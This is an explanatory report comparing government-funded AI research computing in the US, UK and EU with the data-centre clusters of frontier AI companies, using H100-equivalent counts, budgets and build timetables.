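# Public AI research computing compared with the clusters of frontier AI companies

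## How is a public research machine measured against a company's cluster?

A public AI research resource is computing that a government funds or procures and grants to researchers who apply. The United States has the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which is still a pilot. Britain has its AI Research Resource, which includes the Isambard-AI machine in Bristol, and the European Union has a network of AI factories. Most of the users are researchers at universities and public institutes. Frontier companies, the few firms that train the most capable AI models, use far larger sites, which they own or rent. The measured gap between the two can change by a factor of four or more, depending on which speed one quotes, whose share one counts and whether one includes sites that are not yet built.

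Governments bought large computers long before AI needed them. *Computing Commons*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London (Davies and Vipra, 2025), traces this to American defence money, which paid for much of the early work on supercomputers. The US Department of Energy's laboratories later housed some of the world's fastest machines, used for climate models and nuclear weapons simulation. One of these, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, was still the leading computer for AI work at the start of 2019, with 27,648 Nvidia chips. By March 2025 the leader was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, with 200,000 newer chips and over 50 times Summit's performance.

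*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers some 500 machines. Companies' share of their total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public share fell below 20%. The performance of the leading company machines grew by 2.7 times a year, compared with 1.9 times for the leading public machines, a difference that compounds to about eightfold over six years. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the shift towards companies is hard to doubt. The same shift appears in model development. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and the research group Epoch AI found none from academia.

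The public programmes are a response to this. In 2020 the US Congress ordered a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The task force's roadmap, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), based the case for it on an "access divide" between researchers at rich companies and universities and those elsewhere. The UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023) put more weight on national standing. Britain had 1.3% of global computing capacity in November 2022 and no machine among the world's top 25. According to *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026), the programmes share the premise that public provision can widen participation without leaving science dependent on private suppliers.

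Breadth and national competitiveness can diverge, as Davies and Vipra observe, and need different measurements. The NAIRR Task Force distinguished capacity, the ability to support many users, from capability, the ability to train a model that needs a great deal of computing. A resource could have high capacity but almost no capability.

### Chips, speeds and totals

An accelerator is a chip whose design suits the arithmetic of AI, such as an Nvidia GPU or one of Google's TPUs. Its speed is a number of FLOP/s, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Manufacturers quote a peak, the speed a chip would reach if it never had to wait for data. Real training runs do wait, and utilisation is the share of the peak that a run achieves. The arithmetic a run gets through is therefore:

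total FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

Suppose a research group runs 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 30 days at 40% utilisation. Each chip peaks at about 989 teraFLOP/s, or 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, on 16-bit numbers, and 30 days is 2.59 million seconds. The group therefore gets about 10²⁴ FLOP, a small fraction of the computation used to train a frontier model.

The "16-bit" matters a good deal. It is the precision, the number of binary digits the chip uses to hold each number, and with fewer digits the chip works faster and more roughly. There is also a "sparse" mode, in which the chip skips half of the multiplications. It helps only when the model's numbers contain zeros in a set pattern. The datasheet from NVIDIA prints the sparse figures, with an asterisk, so a reader has to halve them to get the ordinary ("dense") speed. For the faster of the two H100 versions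 the range looks like this:

| Arithmetic | One H100 (teraFLOP/s) | 1,000 H100s (exaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, dense | 67 | 0.07 |
| 16-bit, dense | 989 | 0.99 |
| 8-bit, dense | 1,979 | 1.98 |
| 8-bit, sparse | 3,958 | 3.96 |

An announcement of "four exaFLOP/s of AI performance" may thus describe a machine with about 1,000 H100s. Anyone who takes the figure for dense 16-bit speed will think the machine has about 4,000. Readers can also underestimate it, because rankings of scientific supercomputers use 64-bit arithmetic, and the same machine's 64-bit speed is a fifty-ninth of its sparse 8-bit speed. The H100's dense 8-bit speed and its sparse 16-bit speed are both 1,979, so readers can't tell from the number alone which one a source has used.

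Measuring in H100-equivalents avoids most of this problem. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines the measure as a chip's peak dense 8-bit speed divided by that of an H100, multiplied by the number of chips. A Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. The first stage of Colossus 2, xAI's second large site, had roughly 110,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 processors, or 278,000 H100-equivalents (about 2.5 per processor).

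Pilz and colleagues measured speed at 16-bit precision. Measuring at 8-bit instead would not change the ratio for a machine built from H100s, because the H100s and the hardware they are compared with both double in speed. It can change the ratio for machines with older chips. Scientific supercomputers contain many older chips that gain little or no speed at 8-bit, so they look weaker in an 8-bit comparison than in a 16-bit one.

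### What a researcher can use

Installed capacity is the hardware that is in place and running. AI researchers seldom get all of it. General-purpose public supercomputers, such as those of the Department of Energy and the EU's joint supercomputing programme, EuroHPC, also serve climate scientists, physicists and engineers, so Davies and Vipra class them separately from AI-focused programmes. Counting such a machine's full speed as "public AI" includes computing that other fields use.

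Each project gets only an allocation of chip-hours on the shared machine. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that NAIRR's pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, so even a large national total is a poor guide to what a single laboratory could run. An allocation of 100,000 H100-hours, at 40% utilisation and 16-bit speed, yields about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The group could use 1,000 chips for about four days or eleven chips for about a year, but a shared machine may never have 1,000 chips free at once, and few doctoral students can wait a year.

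Announced plans belong in a separate column. The EU's AI gigafactories are still plans, as was the Task Force's roadmap of January 2023, which Congress had yet to fund. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a NAIRR operations centre, whose staff are now working out how a permanent resource will operate.

### Why budgets compare badly

Money seems to offer a common unit, and people use it because budgets are public when chip counts are not. The US NAIRR Task Force put the cost of its plan at $2.6 billion over six years. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That is about 19 times the NAIRR plan's six-year total and about 115 times its annual average.

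Neither is a ratio of computing power. OpenAI rents nearly all of its hardware, so its $50 billion also covers electricity, buildings and the cloud companies' margins, and it must pay rent again next year. A government that buys a machine pays for the chips once and keeps them. The Task Force assumed that the hardware would last six years, with a new $750 million investment every two years. The Task Force's total also covered data, software and training.

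Building costs also distort comparisons between budgets. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a cost of about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power for a large site, where IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware, excluding cooling. Of this, $26 billion goes on servers and networks and $12 billion on construction, land and utilities. A university that puts new chips into a hall it already has avoids much of the construction, land and utilities cost, so its budget understates its computing relative to a company's. The headline totals for partnerships between governments and firms can overstate computing, because they can include private money that nobody has yet committed. Chip counts are a better guide where they exist, and Epoch AI is the best public source of them for company sites.

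### The yardstick: the largest sites

Epoch AI tracks the world's largest AI data centre by computing capacity. The largest had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, when the first Colossus site was growing, and about 760,000 in May 2026, which is a doubling every seven months. The table gives selected readings and Epoch's later estimates for Colossus 2. "Observed" means that Epoch judged the hardware to be operating on that date.

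| Date | Site | Chip owner | H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2024 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 100,000 | observed |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 | observed |
| Dec 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 | observed |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 | observed |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,112,000 | observed |
| Late Nov 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | observed |
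| Early 2027 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,824,000 | projected in Aug 2026 |
| Jan 2028 | Hyperion | Meta | 3,700,000 | projected in June 2026 |

SpaceXAI is the current name of xAI, which became part of Musk's SpaceX in 2026. In Epoch AI's newest reading, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is second with 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, and New Carlisle, Indiana, is third with 818,000. That reading is also close to the older trend, in which doubling every seven months from Epoch's fitted starting point of 93,000 in August 2024 gives about 1.4 million by late November 2026. If one user had all of Colossus 2 at that size, the 100,000 H100-hours in the allocation above would take about four minutes.

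Ranking by power gives a different order. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), dated 6 November, put New Carlisle first with 1,037 megawatts of IT power, ahead of Colossus 2 with 946 and Abilene with 824. By late November Colossus 2 had grown to 1,246 megawatts and led on both measures. New Carlisle has less computing capacity per megawatt than Abilene, about 790 H100-equivalents compared with about 1,240, probably because Amazon fills its sites with its own Trainium chips, while Abilene has recent Nvidia chips.

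Projections need more caution than the table can show. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that Colossus 2 would reach a gigawatt of total power, including cooling, by February 2026. According to the later timeline in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), the site had only 490 megawatts of IT power in April and passed the gigawatt mark around June. Meta's Prometheus was due to reach a million H100-equivalents by October 2026 but had 770,000 in late November. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that on 30 October the forecast for a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, fell from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

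### How far to trust the estimates

Companies rarely publish chip counts, so Epoch's researchers estimate them. They find a site through news, permits or satellite images, then count the cooling units and their fans. They use a statistical model to estimate cooling capacity from the fans, and IT power from the cooling capacity. They then infer which chips are probably inside from the owner's recent purchases, and calculate how many of them the site could power. Colossus 2 is easier to estimate because SpaceX gave processor numbers in a stock-market filing.

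Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the record-holding sites, it expects 80% of computing estimates to be within a factor of 1.3 and the dates to be right to within three months. New Carlisle's 10% lead in power at the start of November was therefore well within the margin of error. The estimates also change after publication. Prometheus held the record in the June series, but an Epoch AI list from earlier in November left it out of the top five, even though fifth place required only 637,000 H100-equivalents. Weeks later it was back in fourth place. The seven-month doubling time is based on ten observations, and when Epoch AI added random errors to the data, the growth rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year, which means a doubling time of between five and ten months. These uncertainties matter when comparing companies with each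 other, but an error of 30 or 40% changes very little in a comparison with a public machine of a few thousand chips.

Incomplete coverage is a bigger limitation. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that its data covered 46% of the world's operating AI computing, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Its researchers looked for the largest sites first, so most of the sites they missed are probably smaller, but they acknowledge that they could have missed a large one outside the United States.

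A site may also serve several companies, or a company that doesn't own it. Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI itself all use Colossus 2. At the older Colossus 1, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), SpaceXAI owns the chips and Anthropic has contracted for the whole capacity. A site's owner may split its capacity among many jobs, and outsiders usually can't tell how. Comparing a public machine with the largest company site may therefore mean comparing it with more computing than any single training run there uses.

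In another respect, the same comparison understates the company's advantage, because a frontier company uses many sites at once. At the end of 2025, the largest single site had about 470,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median estimates are that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million in total (with a range of 1.25 to 2.19 million) and Anthropic about 1.19 million. Much of this computing served customers. About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research and training and half to running its products, so counting only research and training would give OpenAI roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents that December, nearly twice as many as the largest site.

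## How much computing do the American and British research resources offer?

NAIRR has so far had much less money than its planners asked for. Congress did not fund the Task Force's $2.6 billion plan. Instead, in January 2024, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the White House science office opened a pilot using computers that federal agencies already supported and services that companies donated. By the pilot's second anniversary, 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors were taking part, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. GovExec (2026) reports that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026 and is now becoming a permanent part of NSF's AI infrastructure.

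The new operations centre is the first long-term part of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). NSF is giving the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) in Austin. *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations* (Bruch, 2026) describes the centre's job as running a single national portal, training and supporting users, and coordinating the agencies, universities and companies that provide the machines. The award pays for coordination, so the chips have to come from elsewhere. At $7 million a year, it is modest even for that purpose, since the Task Force's plan left about $350 million, or nearly $60 million a year, for everything other than its three rounds of hardware purchases.

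NAIRR's total current cost is hard to determine because NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) includes support for moving it beyond the pilot stage within a $655 million request for all of the agency's AI work. That total also covers research grants, institutes and education, and is 32% below the $965 million in NSF's plan for 2025. Skinner explains that a separate NSF award of $400 million over four years supports 20 laboratories that AI can program remotely, rather than NAIRR.

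### The 2024 estimate

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published the first careful count of the pilot's computing in 2024. CSET added up the speeds of the six computing resources in the pilot as of April 2024, converting their specifications to dense 16-bit speed where possible. The total was 3.77 exaFLOP/s, which CSET equated with about 5,000 H100s. That figure fits the slower version of the chip, which runs at 756 teraFLOP/s, so CSET probably used that version. At the faster version's 989 teraFLOP/s, the total would equal about 3,800 H100s.

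One machine, Summit, provided about 87.5% of this speed, and the Energy Department planned to retire it in October 2024. The other five resources together had fewer than 500 H100-equivalents. Summit also suited small research groups poorly, because applicants had to propose projects that needed at least a fifth of the machine.

CSET then estimated how much of this computing the pilot had allocated to AI projects. The allocations totalled about 3.3 million hours, counted in GPU-hours on some machines and in node-hours (hours on a whole server) on others. Excluding 750,000 hours that were not assigned to a specific machine, CSET put the total at 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming full utilisation. All six resources running at full capacity could deliver that in about ten days, but many of them were already being used for other science.

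### The chips available in January 2026

Summit does not appear among the resources that Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, listed for applicants in January 2026. Five federally supported machines had chips of the H100 generation: DeltaAI in Illinois (456), Expanse in San Diego (136), Bridges-2 in Pittsburgh (80), Vista in Austin (608) and Anvil at Purdue University (80). That makes 1,360. Some of these are GH200s, each of which joins an H100 to a conventional processor and counts as one H100. The same list has 2,136 older Nvidia chips, which can be converted at their dense 16-bit speeds:

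| Chip | Number listed | Speed of each (teraFLOP/s) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and GH200 | 1,360 | 989 | 1,360 |
| A100 | 904 | 312 | 285 |
| A40 | 400 | 150 | 61 |
| V100 | 472 | 125 | 60 |
| RTX 5000 | 360 | 89 | 32 |
| Total | 3,496 | | about 1,800 |

The older chips therefore make up about 60% of the hardware but provide a quarter of the speed. The total is probably slightly low. *DeltaAI Hardware and Network*, from NCSA, the Illinois centre that runs the machine, reports that NSF and NAIRR funded 132 of DeltaAI's nodes. Each node has four chips, which makes 528 rather than 456. NCSA's *Delta Hardware and Network* also lists 64 H200s in the neighbouring Delta machine. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same arithmetic speed, so the two corrections bring the total to a little over 1,900.

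Sharing makes a bigger difference, because many of the same computers also serve ACCESS, NSF's general programme for research computing. Johnson, in *Investing in the Future of Research*, reports that after NAIRR-funded upgrades, Delta and DeltaAI were providing 2.6 million A100-equivalent hours a year to the pilot's projects. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, that equals about 300 A100s running continuously, or fewer than 100 H100s at 16-bit speed. The two machines have several times that capacity. Access to Vista is split between researchers in the University of Texas system, who apply through the university's own AI centre, and everyone else, whom TACC sends to NAIRR.

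The count of 1,800 also leaves out private contributions, some of which are hard to express in chips, such as access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. NSF also announced a donation of a million H100-hours from the cloud company Voltage Park, equal to 114 chips running for a year. Microsoft and IBM were offering cloud computing in January 2026, but Nvidia, Amazon and Google had paused their cloud offers. The pauses may have hurt ambitious projects most. *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) counts 266 projects with agency support and 172 with industry support by the end of March 2025, including some with both, and notes that the largest computing awards came through industry and the Energy Department.

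The total also excludes specialised hardware, including 336 of Intel's Gaudi chips in San Diego, two systems from the chip company Cerebras in Pittsburgh, and a testbed at Argonne National Laboratory with machines from four manufacturers. Counting these would raise the total somewhat, but software written for Nvidia chips often needs reworking before it runs on them.

Getting an allocation is fairly quick by the standards of research funding. At least two reviewers assess each proposal, which can be up to three pages long, and a committee matches successful projects to machines. Dahan and colleagues promised a decision within three months and a start one to three weeks later. Researchers must use their computing time within a year and publish the results openly. A smaller start-up grant for first experiments lasts up to three months, with a decision in two weeks.

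### Horizon

TACC opened Horizon, NSF's new flagship supercomputer, to early users in November 2026. TACC's *Horizon User Guide* (2026) lists 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and 20 exaFLOP/s at 16-bit precision. That is 5,000 teraFLOP/s per chip, about twice a Blackwell's dense speed, so the 20 exaFLOP/s is almost certainly a sparse figure. Halving it gives 10 dense exaFLOP/s, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's ratio of about 2.5 H100s per processor of this kind gives the same number.

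One machine therefore has more than five times the speed of everything in the January table combined. All its GPU nodes are also on one network, which matters for large jobs. The biggest group of modern chips in the January list was Vista's, with 608.

It is unclear how much of Horizon will be available to AI researchers through NAIRR. According to TACC's *NSF Leadership-Class Computing Facility*, the facility that houses Horizon is "envisioned as a key element" of a future NAIRR. But it is meant to serve all of science, and the first research teams include people who model earthquakes, galaxies and viruses. TACC's *Horizon System Now Accepting Early Operation* invited only large-scale requests at first, with smaller grants to follow. Some of the hardware may also be unavailable to researchers elsewhere in the country. When the University of Texas bought its more than 4,000 Blackwell chips,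 it set aside over 1,000 for its own researchers, according to UT Austin News' *UT Eclipses 5,000 GPUs To Increase Dominance in Open-Source AI* (2025). If those are Horizon's chips, the national share is closer to 7,500 H100-equivalents.

Horizon also shows how long a public machine takes to arrive. NSF chose TACC to begin planning the facility after a call for proposals in 2017. The design went through reviews in 2020, 2022 and 2023, and construction began in July 2024. About half the GPU racks were running in mid-May 2026, according to Schopf (2026), and all of them were running by July, when TACC published *Opening The Future of Science* (2026). The part built from conventional processors is still to come. Antypas put the cost of the whole facility, including four partner sites, at about $457 million, and NSF expects to spend another $40 million a year running it.

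### The Energy Department's machines

The largest public computers in the United States belong to the Department of Energy and are mostly outside NAIRR. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has about 38,000 AMD accelerators. They equal roughly 14,700 H100s at 16-bit precision but only half that at 8-bit, because, unlike H100s, they gain no speed from the lower precision. Aurora, at Argonne near Chicago, has more than 60,000 Intel accelerators, equal to roughly 50,000 H100s on peak speed. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is similar in size, but it is used mainly for nuclear weapons work, and outside researchers can't apply to use it for ordinary projects.

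Researchers from universities, companies and laboratories in any country can apply for time on Frontier and Aurora through INCITE, the department's main competition, which favours projects that need a large part of a machine. A materials science group at the University of Texas has run its code on 6,000 of Aurora's GPUs, more than four times the number of H100-class chips in NAIRR's January list. An American academic can therefore get computing on this scale if the project wins against physics and climate proposals and the software runs well on AMD or Intel chips. NAIRR is far more useful for a doctoral student who wants eight H100s next month.

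The Department of Energy has announced much bigger AI machines. In October 2025 it announced plans with Nvidia and Oracle for Solstice, a computer at Argonne with 100,000 Blackwell chips. If each chip is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, Solstice would have the computing power of 250,000 H100s, many times that of anything NSF has funded.

### Britain's AI Research Resource

Britain has put most of its money into one large AI machine, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, which cost £225 million. Its 5,448 GH200 chips count as about 5,400 H100-equivalents, three times NAIRR's January total. Excluding the Energy Department's machines, this gave Britain a clear lead over the United States in computing built for public AI research until Horizon opened.

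The second machine, Dawn, is at the University of Cambridge. It has 1,024 Intel accelerators, each with about 84% of an H100's peak speed, which adds some 860 H100-equivalents and brings the British total to about 6,300. In January 2026 the government announced £36 million for another Cambridge machine, not counted in that total, and said it would make the centre's computing six times as powerful. If the comparison is with Dawn's peak speed, this means about 5,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Isambard-AI provides.

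Isambard-AI's chips could supply at most 47.7 million chip-hours a year, if they ran with no maintenance or idle time. That is enough for 477 grants of 100,000 hours each or a handful of very large projects, and a national resource with one main machine has to choose between these uses continually. The government can judge the results by comparing later studies with a baseline evaluation by London Economics, a consultancy, published in November 2026.

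### The 2030 target

The government's target is to expand the resource twentyfold, to 420 "AI exaFLOPS", by 2030. The unit needs decoding. Isambard-AI's advertised speed is 21 AI exaFLOPS, and 5,448 chips at 3,958 teraFLOP/s each come to 21.6, so the unit is sparse 8-bit speed. On that basis the target is:

420 exaFLOP/s ÷ 3,958 teraFLOP/s ≈ 106,000 H100-equivalents

The largest company site reached roughly the size of the British target in September 2024.

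Part of the expansion is to come from a £750 million machine with a mixture of chip types, due in 2030. Isambard-AI cost about £41,000 per H100-equivalent, and at that price £750 million would buy only 18,000. If the new machine had to supply all the remaining computing needed to meet the target, each H100-equivalent would have to cost about £7,500, between a sixth and a fifth of Isambard-AI's price. Chips improve quickly, and the price could conceivably fall that far in five years, but the target more likely depends on other purchases as well.

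The table compares these machines with Colossus 2 at its late November size of 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. That figure, from Epoch AI, is at 8-bit precision, while those for the existing public machines are at 16-bit.

| Public resource | H100-equivalents | Status | Colossus 2 is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR's listed machines | 1,800 | installed, January 2026 | about 820 times |
| Isambard-AI and Dawn | 6,300 | installed | about 230 times |
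| Horizon's GPUs | 10,000 | installed, early users only | about 150 times |
| Aurora | 50,000 | installed, shared with all sciences | about 30 times |
| UK resource in 2030 | 106,000 | target | about 14 times |

The last row compares a future British resource with a present-day company site, so it makes Britain's position look better than it is. Britain's twentyfold growth over five years would mean doubling about every 14 months. The largest company site has been doubling about every seven months, and five years at that rate would multiply it by roughly 380. This is not a forecast, since shortages of power or chips, or impatient investors, could slow the companies down. But for Britain to keep its present ratio to the largest site, that site's doubling time would have to rise to about 14 months and stay there until 2030.

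## How much will the EU gigafactories and sovereign AI funds add?

Europe's largest public AI machine is JUPITER, a supercomputer at the Jülich research centre in western Germany. The EU and 38 participating states run EuroHPC through a Joint Undertaking (JU), whose *Tender Specifications* (2026) estimate JUPITER's capacity at about 24,000 H100-equivalents. Official summaries tend to round this to 25,000 processors. JUPITER's capacity is more than four times that of Isambard-AI and about a sixtieth of Colossus 2's in late November 2026.

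JUPITER belongs to a network of 19 AI factories in 16 countries. An AI factory is a EuroHPC supercomputer, often an upgraded one, plus staff who help people use it. EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the total investment at €2.6 billion, an average of about €140 million per factory, so most of the others are far smaller than JUPITER. Researchers, companies and public bodies apply for time through open calls, and start-ups and small firms get free support. Scientists in fields other than AI also use JUPITER.

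A second European machine of this class, Alice Recoque in France, should arrive in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). The organisation's July 2026 press release already listed it among its "deployed" computers, so it is easy to count the machine too early.

### The gigafactory plan

In February 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced that the EU would mobilise €20 billion for AI gigafactories. BeBeez's trade report *European Commission receives 76 expressions of interest for AI gigafactories initiative* (July 2025) described three to five sites with 100,000 AI chips each. The Commission counts 77 informal proposals, covering 60 sites in 16 countries.

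The formal call came on 30 July 2026 and was larger in most respects. It allows for up to seven sites and up to €10 billion of EU and national money, and the Commission expects at least €20 billion of private investment (Agence Europe, *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*).

The form of public funding also changed. EuroHPC JU's draft slides from 2025 proposed grants of up to 35% of the cost of the computing equipment, with guaranteed purchases of computing time as an alternative. The call itself uses purchases. A consortium of companies and investors raises the money, builds the site and operates it, while the EU and national governments commit in advance to buy computing time there. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes this as guaranteed demand, which secures part of the consortium's revenue.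 Payments start only once the site is running and continue for five years, so the investors bear the loss if it is never finished. The EU pays at most 17% of the equipment cost and the governments at least match it, so the public contribution is still about a third.

The call has two lots, for medium and large sites, and each site grows in two phases. The chip counts in the table are minimums for the whole site at the end of each phase.

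| | Lot 1 (medium) | Lot 2 (large) | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | up to 4 | up to 3 | up to 7 |
| Phase 1, H100-equivalents per site | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 in total |
| Phase 2, H100-equivalents per site | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 in total |
| EU money per site, Phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion in total |
| Further EU money per site, Phase 2 | up to €400 million | up to €800 million | up to €4 billion in total |

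Only the Phase 1 money is firm, and with national matching it comes to €2 billion, a fifth of the headline figure. The rest depends on the EU's budget for 2028–2034, which is still under negotiation. The 17% limit could also keep spending below the maximum. A large site would need about €5.9 billion of computing equipment before the EU's share reached €1 billion, but the call's estimate for an entire gigafactory is "at least EUR 4–5 billion".

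### Timetable and bids

The deadline for both lots was originally 12 November 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gives 3 December 2026 for Lot 2 and 4 February 2027 for Lot 1. Lot 1 has two more months so that governments can finish their budget procedures and commit their share.

EuroHPC JU expected to select the winners in early 2027, according to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The winners then have up to 18 months from signing their contracts to start operating. The timetable presented at the June information session left roughly two months between the deadline and contract signing, so operations would start by about August 2028 for Lot 2 and October 2028 for Lot 1. Phase 2 can take another 12 months once funding is available, so full-sized gigafactories are unlikely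 before 2029.

Some of the likely bidders have doubts. Germany is in Lot 2, and on the day of that deadline *Bericht* (2026) reported that the construction company Hochtief was losing two important partners in its planned bid. *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium* (Seyfferth, 2026), citing the newspaper Handelsblatt, identifies them as the telecoms company Vodafone and the web-hosting company Ionos. Deutsche Telekom had not decided to invest either. Its chief executive, Tim Höttges, said in November that its investors could not finance a site on the call's terms (Bernhard, *Ausverkauft*). Telekom's existing commercial AI site in Munich is sold out and about to double its number of chips, so the company's objection is to the call's terms rather than to AI data centres in general.

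Other groups are still forming. Polarise (2026), a German cloud company, said in August that it intended to bid as part of a consortium. Nokia, the telecoms operator Telia and three other firms want to bid together for a gigafactory linking sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden (Stan, 2026). All four countries have joined Lot 1, so the firms presumably have until February to bid.

### What "100,000 processors" means

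The call's minimums are in H100-equivalents, but its conversion differs from Epoch AI's. EuroHPC JU scores each chip on a weighted mix of speeds (5% for 32-bit arithmetic, 35% for 16-bit, 37.5% for 8-bit and 22.5% for 4-bit) and adjusts for how fast the chip can read its memory. An H100 can't do 4-bit arithmetic in hardware, so it scores zero on that part, while newer chips score highly.

Nvidia's GB200 therefore counts as 3.44 H100s in the call and about 2.5 in Epoch AI's estimates. Nearly all of the difference comes from the 4-bit speeds. With Nvidia's published figures, the call's formula gives 3.44, or about 2.45 without the 4-bit term.

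A consortium could thus meet the 100,000 minimum with about 29,000 GB200s, which Epoch AI would count as 73,000 H100-equivalents. Anyone who reads "100,000 processors" as 100,000 actual GB200s will get 250,000. The call also sets minimum power capacities of 120 megawatts for a medium site and 150 for a large one, and these suggest a figure in between:

| Basis | One large site | All seven sites |
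|---|---|---|
| Chip minimum met with GB200s, in Epoch AI's measure | 73,000 | 436,000 |
| Chip minimum in the call's own measure | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| Power minimum filled as densely as OpenAI's Abilene site | 186,000 | 1,150,000 |
| Minimum misread as a number of GB200s | 250,000 | 1,500,000 |

The third row is probably somewhat too high, because the call's definition of power load includes some supporting equipment and bidders can argue for a lower minimum. Scoring rewards size up to 200,000 H100-equivalents for a large site, so consortia may build more than the minimum, but they get no public money beyond the ceilings.

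The original plan may have been more ambitious than the current one. If the 100,000 chips per site planned in 2025 were of the GB200's generation, three to five sites would have had 750,000 to 1.25 million H100-equivalents. The seven sites in the call could meet their minimums with 436,000 in total.

Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. The seven gigafactories will at best be finishing Phase 1 later that year. If they meet the Phase 1 minimum with GB200s, they will together have about 160,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's measure. Hyperion would then be 23 times as large as all seven combined and more than 120 times as large as a single Lot 2 site. At full size, whenever they reach it, the seven would have between about an eighth and a third of Hyperion's projected capacity, depending on whether they only meet the chip minimum or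 use all their power capacity.

The gigafactories would still be a big change for Europe. According to Quartz (2026), the Commission expects them and the AI factories to more than double the EU's AI computing capacity.

### How much would be public?

Most of a gigafactory's capacity will go to commercial customers. The call gives budgets for the public purchases, and the share of the machine they buy depends on the price. Suppose the average price is €2 for an hour of one H100-equivalent. Five years contain about 43,800 hours, so the firm Phase 1 money would buy:

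€2 billion ÷ €2 ÷ 43,800 hours ≈ 23,000 H100-equivalents

That is about 10% of the 220,000 minimum, or roughly one more JUPITER. At €1 an hour it would be 46,000, or 21%.

The cap on public spending gives a rough check on the public share. The EU and the governments together can pay up to about 34% of equipment costs. On Epoch AI's figures, equipment is about two-thirds of the cost of building a large site, so this is around 23% of the total. The price of computing time also has to cover electricity and staff, which lowers the public share, although discounts for public buyers would raise it. Höttges estimates that the tender would fill at most 10–15% of a site, compared with the 30–35% first planned. He also complained that operators must hold 60% of their capacity for public use. That seems inconsistent with the budgets, and he may have meant the rule that 60% of the time bought from large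 sites goes to development tools and direct access to the chips.

The remaining 40% of public time at large sites, and half of it at medium ones, goes to ready-made AI services, which the call aims mainly at public administrations and small firms. At €2 an hour, that leaves about 13,000 H100-equivalents suited to people who train their own models, which researchers will share with start-ups and other developers. France, for example, has promised €100 million for computing time for its public administrations, including research and hospitals. Operators need only try, on a "best-efforts basis", to set aside a single large block of chips for an exceptionally heavy job, such as training a large model.

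The other customers may include the American cloud companies. Open Future points out that the call lets them rent large parts of a site as anchor customers, and that the call's sovereignty conditions may not cover the services they sell from there. A gigafactory could then meet every requirement while much of its capacity went to the companies Europe wants to depend on less.

### What sovereign AI funds buy

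A sovereign AI fund is state money meant to build AI capacity under national control. Governments use the label for different purchases: computers for researchers, cheap computing time for firms, shares in companies, and data centres with commercial tenants. The figures below date from 2024 and 2025, and some of the programmes have probably grown since.

| Programme | Budget | Main purchase | Computing at that date |
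|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy | C$2 billion (2024) | research computers, data centres and time for firms | main new supercomputer not yet built, late 2025 |
| IndiaAI Mission | ₹10,372 crore, about US$1.25 billion (2024) | subsidised time on private companies' chips, among other things | about 38,000 chips on offer, late 2025 |
| South Korea's GPU purchase | ₩1.46 trillion (2025) | chips in private data centres for national use | about 13,000 chips ordered, 2025 |
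| Britain's Sovereign AI fund | up to £500 million (2025) | company shares and support | no machine of its own |
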